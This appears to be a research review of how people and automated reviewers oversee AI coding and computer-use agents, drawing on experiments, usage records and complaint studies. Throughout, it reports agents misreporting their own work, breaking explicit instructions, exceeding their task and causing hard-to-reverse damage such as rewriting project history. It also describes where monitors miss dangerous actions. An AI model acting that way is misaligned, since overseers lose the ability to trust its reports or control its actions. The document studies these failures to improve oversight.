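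The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

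Like the agent, the reviewer has to infer what a short goal authorises. Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The reviewer rarely blocked harmless work, stopping 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

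### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this reviewer with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

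The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one side caught, so readers can calculate the full overlap.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, and adding the testers' catches would have raised the total by only six, to 943. At their overall catch rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too. The combined total is only a calculation, because the testers did not work alongside the reviewer and might have been less careful if they had.

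Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have had no reason to expect a dangerous one. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but people who don't understand a command need a better description of it. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If people who clicked through quickly saw more prompts, part of the decline could come from differences between testers.

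The testers were not protecting their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "allow". Developers would probably be more careful with their own work, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the reviewer. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether some people were reliably careful or everyone caught such commands occasionally. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the reviewer refused in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic also sells the product it tested, so an independent replication would be valuable.

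In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But he pointed out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about protection against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. He also planned to put more effort into running agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. Such limits work even when neither a person nor a reviewer notices the danger.

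Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which people missed most dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if people can review a few important actions much more carefully than a long series of routine ones. In real use, people reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, which is consistent with this idea, though plans may simply need changing more often. The experiment had no group that reviewed only a few important actions, so its results don't show how much better such a group would have done.

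In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, which many people use for work other than programming. The safety results come only from Claude Code, so they may not apply to tasks such as sorting family photos.

### Rules that people write in advance

Standing rules could spare users many of these decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested them with 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

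One group approved or refused each action. Another group used an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. All the prompts described actions in plain language.

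| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user was asked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer passes on some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but had the weakest protection. After adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from the automated reviewer was less certain after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

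The protection was weak mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision, and they often said yes when the prompt came. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach without affecting any necessary action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known the effect of "never" in advance, and a blanket ban might reasonably have seemed too strict.

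It isn't clear why people who wrote rules approved more of the actions they were asked about. Those who had chosen "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts, so those who saw them may have been more permissive to begin with. However, people who wrote rules still blocked the smallest proportion of overreach of the three designs, even counting everything their "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's experiment didn't test this explanation, and people's ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between designs.

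Some approvals of overreach were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, although the tasks did not require it. Comparing approvals with what participants had said beforehand gives better evidence of lapses. When people had said the agent should never take an action but their later rule was "ask", they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details.

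The automated reviewer in this experiment identified every case of overreach, but almost half went ahead because the user approved them. Detecting overreach is therefore not enough to stop it if the decision goes back to someone who is likely to approve it. Anthropic's reviewer avoids this weakness by blocking the action first, but it sometimes blocks something the user wanted.

People asked to approve every action did much better here than Anthropic's testers, refusing 60% of the overreaching actions. They may have done better because they read plain descriptions of familiar actions, answered only 18 prompts, or often had a reason to refuse. The simulation used no real money or accounts. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group after the original random assignment had ended, but found a similar result when using only the original participants.

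Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow those messages automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so they are not good evidence that a user wants the same decision made automatically. Asking the user to confirm the new rule would help if they think about it before approving it.

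### Describing consequences instead of commands

A plain description of one action may still leave out the most important fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from detailed invoices the user wanted to keep private. To refuse for the right reason, the user has to connect the request with something that happened several steps earlier.

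Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that makes this connection for the user. It shows the user's original restriction, the exact action the agent is about to take, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In the example, the screen shows that the file contains material from the invoices and would go to the auditor, but it does not indicate whether this breaks the restriction. The user can open the supporting records, which come from the system's log rather than the agent's own account.

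The researchers compared four approval screens, with 20 volunteers using each one. Each volunteer made 12 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken the user's restrictions, and the other half were legitimate.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
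| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them is the fairest test of describing consequences. The consequence screen did about eight percentage points better after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from 20 points better to four points worse. The design is promising, but its benefit over a complete log is still uncertain. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen.

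People took twice as long to decide with the consequence screen as with the short description and found the work more demanding. Fifty decisions at that speed would take almost 28 minutes, so such a screen seems better suited to a few important actions than to every command. Constant practice at finding forbidden requests may also have kept people alert in the experiment, and these requests would be much rarer in everyday use.

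On the laptop, the harness could show a message in place of the deletion command, such as "This permanently deletes 214 files, including 31 videos with no other copy on this computer." It could count the files and look for copies itself instead of relying on the agent's opinion that they are unused. But a confident message can mislead people if it is wrong. In a separate test without participants, the system meant to supply these statements detected 89% of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice an incorrect or incomplete statement, and they say such a study is necessary.

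### Preventing problems and correcting them

Even a good approval screen depends on the user recognising a problem when it appears. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. It compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user was involved.

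Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on a plan, but those strategies did not improve people's success at correcting visible problematic actions to the same extent. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

This result is more favourable to planning than He and colleagues' result, perhaps because half of the plans in their study were deliberately flawed. A sound plan might keep an agent from running into problems without the user having to improve it. If so, plans would be more useful for preventing problems than for helping people notice them.

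### Checking a finished answer

Once an agent has finished, a user can take more time to check the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make the trace more useful for this check. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system described earlier. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

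In the first study, people used the ordinary interface to do three tasks at once. They had to add a pizza to an online order, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe website, and work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Among completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items according to the log, and the participant believed this, although the basket contained two.

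Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked at it only if the final answer seemed strange. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the trace:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main steps.
- **Citation:** a written explanation in which the user could click on a claim to see the screenshot behind it.
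- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of assumptions the agent had made.

When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the specification. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one of them out badly. The specification got people to focus on the answer, though they also took longer. People used each design on different tasks, so some of the difference in accuracy could be due to how hard those tasks were.

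The third study compared the ordinary display with an improved version of the specification that was linked to the full trace. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
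| Average time when people correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Judging by the published averages, people found 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display. When people missed an error, they were considerably more confident with the new display, which could make them less likely to check again.

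These results are imprecise because the study was small. The uncertainty interval for the time saved on errors includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes it. Many participants also used the web to redo parts of a task, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's trace, so it presented the agent's self-report more clearly but repeated its mistakes. A requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. A list of assumptions seems safer, because users can check an entry such as "assumed that nobody in the family lives in Washington state" against their own knowledge. Participants liked these lists, but the study did not test them separately from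 the checklist.

### Errors without a warning

People may also need a reason to start checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained an error that the tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

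Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked enough. Participants resolved only 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that similarly found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

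People's own accounts of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. The sixteen participants who caught one silent error and missed the other said, on average, that they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they caught the error. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into fixing the error. On the tasks where they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A record of clicks and keystrokes could therefore make careful checking look like inactivity.

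Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people need to know the work to supervise a machine that does it.

Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They may have learned to check more carefully after seeing the results of their earlier work, but they had also had more practice. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right any better than before.

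A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If alertness does fade after a single good result, the earlier proposal to plant known errors in agents' work would require planting them often to keep people careful.

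## Usage records: how much freedom users give agents

Companies that sell agents hold records of millions of sessions of real work, which show when people approved an action, interrupted the agent or changed a setting. People in experiments, by contrast, know that someone is studying them and usually have little to lose.

### Anthropic's study of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code and from the company's public API, which other firms use to build their own agents on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API records covered a wider range of uses, but the researchers could study only one tool call at a time. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

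They divided sessions into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

| Measure in Claude Code | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
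| Length of a typical (median) turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Questions from Claude | More than twice as frequent on the most complex tasks as on the simplest |

The longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when a new model came out. Anthropic therefore suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. But turn length is only a rough measure of freedom. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from client companies, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process.

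The figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start, so the change from 20% to 40% may not show how much a typical person loosens control over time.

Anthropic also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval for an action. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to make public. By contrast, it found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted agents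 in 4.5%. The two studies covered different users and may have counted different kinds of stop as questions. Neither shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

### Skill or complacency?

Experienced users used automatic approval more than newcomers did, but they also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people become better supervisors with experience. But they may instead become complacent, stop checking most actions and step in only when a problem is obvious.

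Some of the rise in interruptions would happen under either reading, because users who have turned off permission prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. A fair comparison would count refusals and interruptions together. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to supervision. In Anthropic's sample, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic doesn't break these reasons down by how experienced the user was.

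Even if every interruption corrected a mistake, a higher interruption rate would not prove that users were supervising better. Suppose six of a newcomer's 100 turns go wrong and the newcomer interrupts five of them. An experienced user takes on harder tasks, so 18 of 100 turns go wrong, and the user interrupts nine of them. The interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% of turns, as in Anthropic's data, but the share of faulty turns that the user catches falls from 83% to 50%.

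Some evidence links users' skill to how much freedom they give agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users it rated as experts and five for those it rated as novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Experts seem able to delegate more and still recover from problems.

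However, these ratings measured knowledge of the task, not practice with agents. Claude also based them partly on whether the user tended to correct it, so a link between expertise and successful steering was partly built into the measure. In a separate report on its wider user base, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses. This is more direct evidence about the effect of practice, but success in a conversation doesn't show how well people catch an agent's unwanted actions.

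Baumann and colleagues found less reassuring evidence when they compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept with sessions in which the developer and the agent both wrote some. Developers objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts in both kinds of session, so those who left the writing to the agent were hardly passive. But the changes from agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in the shared sessions. The projects may have differed, and an automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, but frequent objections clearly don't guarantee that developers check the code carefully.

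A third possibility is that users are overloaded. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. They may know that they should check more but lack the time or energy.

The study suggested earlier would follow the same users for months to test their predictions. It could also distinguish between these readings if experts checked a random sample of the sessions for unwanted actions.

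| What to compare as users gain experience | If they are growing more skilled | If they are growing complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unwanted actions that they stop or undo | Rises | Falls |
| When they step in | Earlier, often before any damage | Later, after an obvious failure |
| Which runs they watch | Mostly risky or unfamiliar ones | Few, whatever the risk |

The comparison would need to use tasks of similar difficulty and, where possible, the same version of the agent. Overload would look much like complacency in this table, but it should ease when people have fewer agents to watch or more time to watch them.

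### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article had put the figure at 93%. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from the rate alone, because most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval.

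Suppose an agent needs approval for 1,000 actions, 20 of which the user doesn't want. A careful user who refuses those 20, plus ten harmless actions that look doubtful, approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average stops fewer than one of the unwanted actions.

A reviewer can approve almost every request and still be attentive enough to catch most cases of agents going too far. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approved about 99% of the requests it received in real use. In a separate test with invented cases of agents going too far, it blocked 90.3%.

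Better evidence of inattention would come from how long people look at a prompt, whether they open the details, and how they respond to requests known to be dangerous. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured their responses to such requests, so it is more informative about attention than the 97% figure.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. But a plan may be easier to judge than a command, and users see it when changing course is still easy, so the higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that they read plans more carefully than commands.

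### Rules that let almost anything through

Settings show how much freedom people give an agent before a session starts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some commands to run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

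Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, though it's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule allows almost as much as the first, because Python code can also delete files. On the laptop, someone tired of approving a harmless script that measures folder sizes might allow "python", which would also let an agent empty the photo library without asking.

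Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let agents run any command beginning with "python" without approval. They blame frequent approval prompts, which push people to set rules that are too loose or to switch the limits off. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with three times for an automated reviewer.

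A setting doesn't always reflect a deliberate choice, though. One user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, thought the permission setting kept failing to save. The reply in the support thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, explained that the approval card for a command had a ticked box that turned on automatic review, so clicking "Run" both approved the command and changed the mode. A usage record would show that the user had switched to automatic review, when they had only meant to run one command.

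The settings are also weak evidence of how risky a particular session is. Skipping prompts is much safer on a disposable copy of a project than on a computer full of family photos, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts were isolated in this way.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared what went wrong in real sessions under manual approval and under auto mode, its automated reviewer. The sessions date from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. Anthropic started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used only those from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis.

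A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 was a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible damage to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

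Unlike the tester experiment, these were real projects with real consequences, and both sets of results point in the same direction. But users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one. Those who chose manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to count as serious.

Another problem is that the percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions in each mode include ten with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they flag 159 manual sessions in total, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 417 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also trigger flags, the rate is 2.4%. These rates would match the published figures even though the two modes were equally safe. The bias could also run the other way and understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't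 give the number of sessions or the share that its systems flagged in each mode.

It's also unclear how much users reviewed in manually approved sessions. Broad allow rules still apply under manual approval, so some harmful commands may have run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so some of its advantage could come from that rather than from the reviewer's better judgement. If so, designers could get that part of the advantage by banning such rules, without adding a reviewer.

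An experiment could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning new users to one of the two modes, then grading a random sample of all their sessions. Until someone runs one, the 6.3% and 2.4% figures are a reason to take automated review seriously, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

### What developers complained about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for misalignment, meaning a breakdown between developer and agent that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected. Their dataset of 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 combined two public collections, one of them an earlier release of SWE-chat.

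A language model picked out possible episodes, and a second pass threw out almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The researchers sorted the episodes into seven main kinds, and an episode could belong to more than one.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | 38% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
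| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Built a page that scrolls endlessly when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Claimed that tests or an upload had succeeded |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke a feature that had worked |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed temporary files for a fault in one particular file |
| Did more than asked | 10% | Treated a question as permission to change the code |
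| Ran a faulty command | 3% | Used the wrong file path |

The most common problem is that the agent breaks an explicit rule, which a more detailed request would not reliably prevent. More detail could help when the agent misreads the developer's intentions. In 44% of those cases, the developer had left an important gap in the request, and the agent filled it with a plausible guess.

In most episodes (90.5%), the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. The boundaries between these levels are uncertain, because the model that graded severity matched the experts' rating only 64% of the time.

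The conversations showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, mainly because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that it has been fixed. In 91.5% of those cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure would be low even if agents were good at finding their own mistakes, because an episode counted only if the developer had complained, which excluded most errors that an agent fixed first.

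Mistakes that nobody noticed are missing for the same reason, and sessions in which developers rejected the work without comment or fixed it by hand also appear free of problems. The 23% for misreporting therefore covers only false reports that developers caught. The earlier study of 5,851 sessions compared agents' reports with their logs, so it could find omissions that nobody had complained about, but it could not show whether those omissions mattered.

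Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per turn in code editors, where people tend to work closely with the agent, and 0.051 on the command line, where they tend to hand over larger jobs. The lower rate may mean that command-line agents do what developers want more often, or that developers there see less of what goes wrong. When command-line agents did cause damage, it reached beyond the code and the current task in about 41% of cases, compared with 16% in editors. For example, an agent might deploy the wrong page to a live website.

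The rate of visible episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken rules and misreporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that model developers can reward working code more easily than obedience or honest reporting. The growing share suggests that users can't count on agents that write better code to report more accurately, though it doesn't mean that agents misreported more often, because the overall rate of episodes fell.

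### Other companies and work outside coding

Records from other companies mostly show how much people delegate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The most intensive 1% of OpenAI's staff ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, several agents at a time. If one of them spent eight hours only supervising, each hour of agent work would get less than seven minutes of attention. But about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

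Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of a group with above-average but less intensive use. Neither company reports how well people caught mistakes while managing several agents.

Jellyfish Research tried to measure supervision as the share of a turn during which a person was active. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of the shorter ones. Turn length itself explains some of this gap, since three minutes of checking is most of a five-minute turn but very little of a two-hour one. The records also don't show whether a user interrupted or added information.

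There is much less evidence about how people use agents outside coding. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) concludes from earlier usage studies that people use agents that can take actions mainly for computer-based work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use was growing faster among people who did not mainly use it for software development, but their study doesn't cover what those people approved or checked.

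Anthropic's API sample includes some other work, such as customer service and finance. About 73% of all the tool calls seemed to have a person involved in some way. That figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex goals (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of all calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million.

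These totals count tool calls, so an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email the user regrets. They also mix company systems with personal use, and they can't show how someone tidying a laptop responds to a prompt about a folder of videos.

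## Failure reports: what goes wrong and what users notice

Usage records show which settings people choose, but rarely how people are harmed when an agent does something they didn't want. Complaints, incident databases and news stories describe that harm. They leave out most tasks that went well and most mistakes nobody noticed, so they are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

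### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. About 83,000 people wrote the posts between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. The term covers an agent that publishes code before its user has reviewed it, even if the code works, but not a service outage or an agent that just can't fix a bug.

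To build their categories, the researchers read posts from each community until they had 120 that described a failure. They then used a language model to search larger samples for failures that fit none of these categories, and reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. They called the result MANDATE, after the names of the groups.

A model then classified all the posts and found 6,623 failures across 4,367 of them. Two researchers labelled 95 posts by hand. Averaged across categories, 95% of the model's labels were correct, but the model found only 66% of the failures the researchers had found.

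The six largest categories contain about two-thirds of the failures.

| What the agent did | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without making progress | 15.4% | Stuck in a loop, it apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Told to fix two errors and touch nothing else, it rewrote much of the project |
| Departed from the expected procedure | 11.5% | It got approval for a plan, then did something else |
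| Misreported its actions | 10.3% | It reported a change to 15 files but had left one of them as it was |
| Wasted time or money | 9.1% | It called a language model for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have worked |
| Went beyond the task | 7.5% | Told to stay in one folder, it edited a settings file in another project |

The examples of a broken instruction and of going beyond the task come from scenarios that a model wrote using several real posts. The other examples are individual users' accounts.

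Stalled and wasteful agents account for almost a quarter of the failures but get little attention in research on oversight. They may also be especially likely to lead to a complaint, because users notice when an agent uses up a day's allowance without finishing anything but may not notice a deletion that it left out of its report.

Complaints about agents that ignored instructions, plans or other expected procedures fell from 31% to 21% of the Reddit total over the 18 months, but Tang and colleagues found that broken rules made up a growing share of the problems in recorded coding sessions. Both results could be right. A growing share of the Reddit complaints were about stalled and wasteful agents, which the session study had no category for. The share about ignored procedures could therefore have fallen even if the number of those complaints stayed the same.

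### What experienced users remember and recognise

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents often, most of them software engineers or researchers. Each person first described a time when an agent's work had gone wrong. They then reviewed five of the 23 categories, each with a short scenario. For each category, they said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and whether they would delegate similar work again.

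Without prompting, only 36 people recalled a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered just 14 categories. People then read scenarios, and at least one person recognised each of the 23 from experience. For example, 13 of 16 people had seen an agent respond to criticism with excessive flattery or apology, but nobody had mentioned this in their first answer.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that unaided memory is a poor guide to what people have experienced. They are probably right, but the figure of 14 is less striking than it sounds because the question asked for only one incident. If 36 people each named one of the 23 categories at random, only about 18 categories would come up on average.

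People tended to rate the failure categories they considered more serious as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Bypassing a security control had an average severity of 4.2 out of 5 and exposing private information 4.1, compared with 1.8 for wrongly describing the available tools.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less severe than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They also rated it as easier to notice and were more willing to delegate again. But people with experience rated their own most recent case, while everyone else rated an imagined one. Someone imagining a bypassed security control may picture a disaster, while someone who has seen it happen may remember a setting that took a minute to restore. People whose agents did serious damage may also have stopped using agents, and a survey of frequent users would then miss them.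 The survey also misses failures that users never noticed, which makes the experienced ones seem easier to notice than they are.

This difference between real and imagined cases could also explain part of the −0.61 correlation, because most ratings of rarely experienced failures were for imagined cases. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since average severity differed by more than two points between categories. The correlation suggests which failures users expect to miss but doesn't measure how many they miss.

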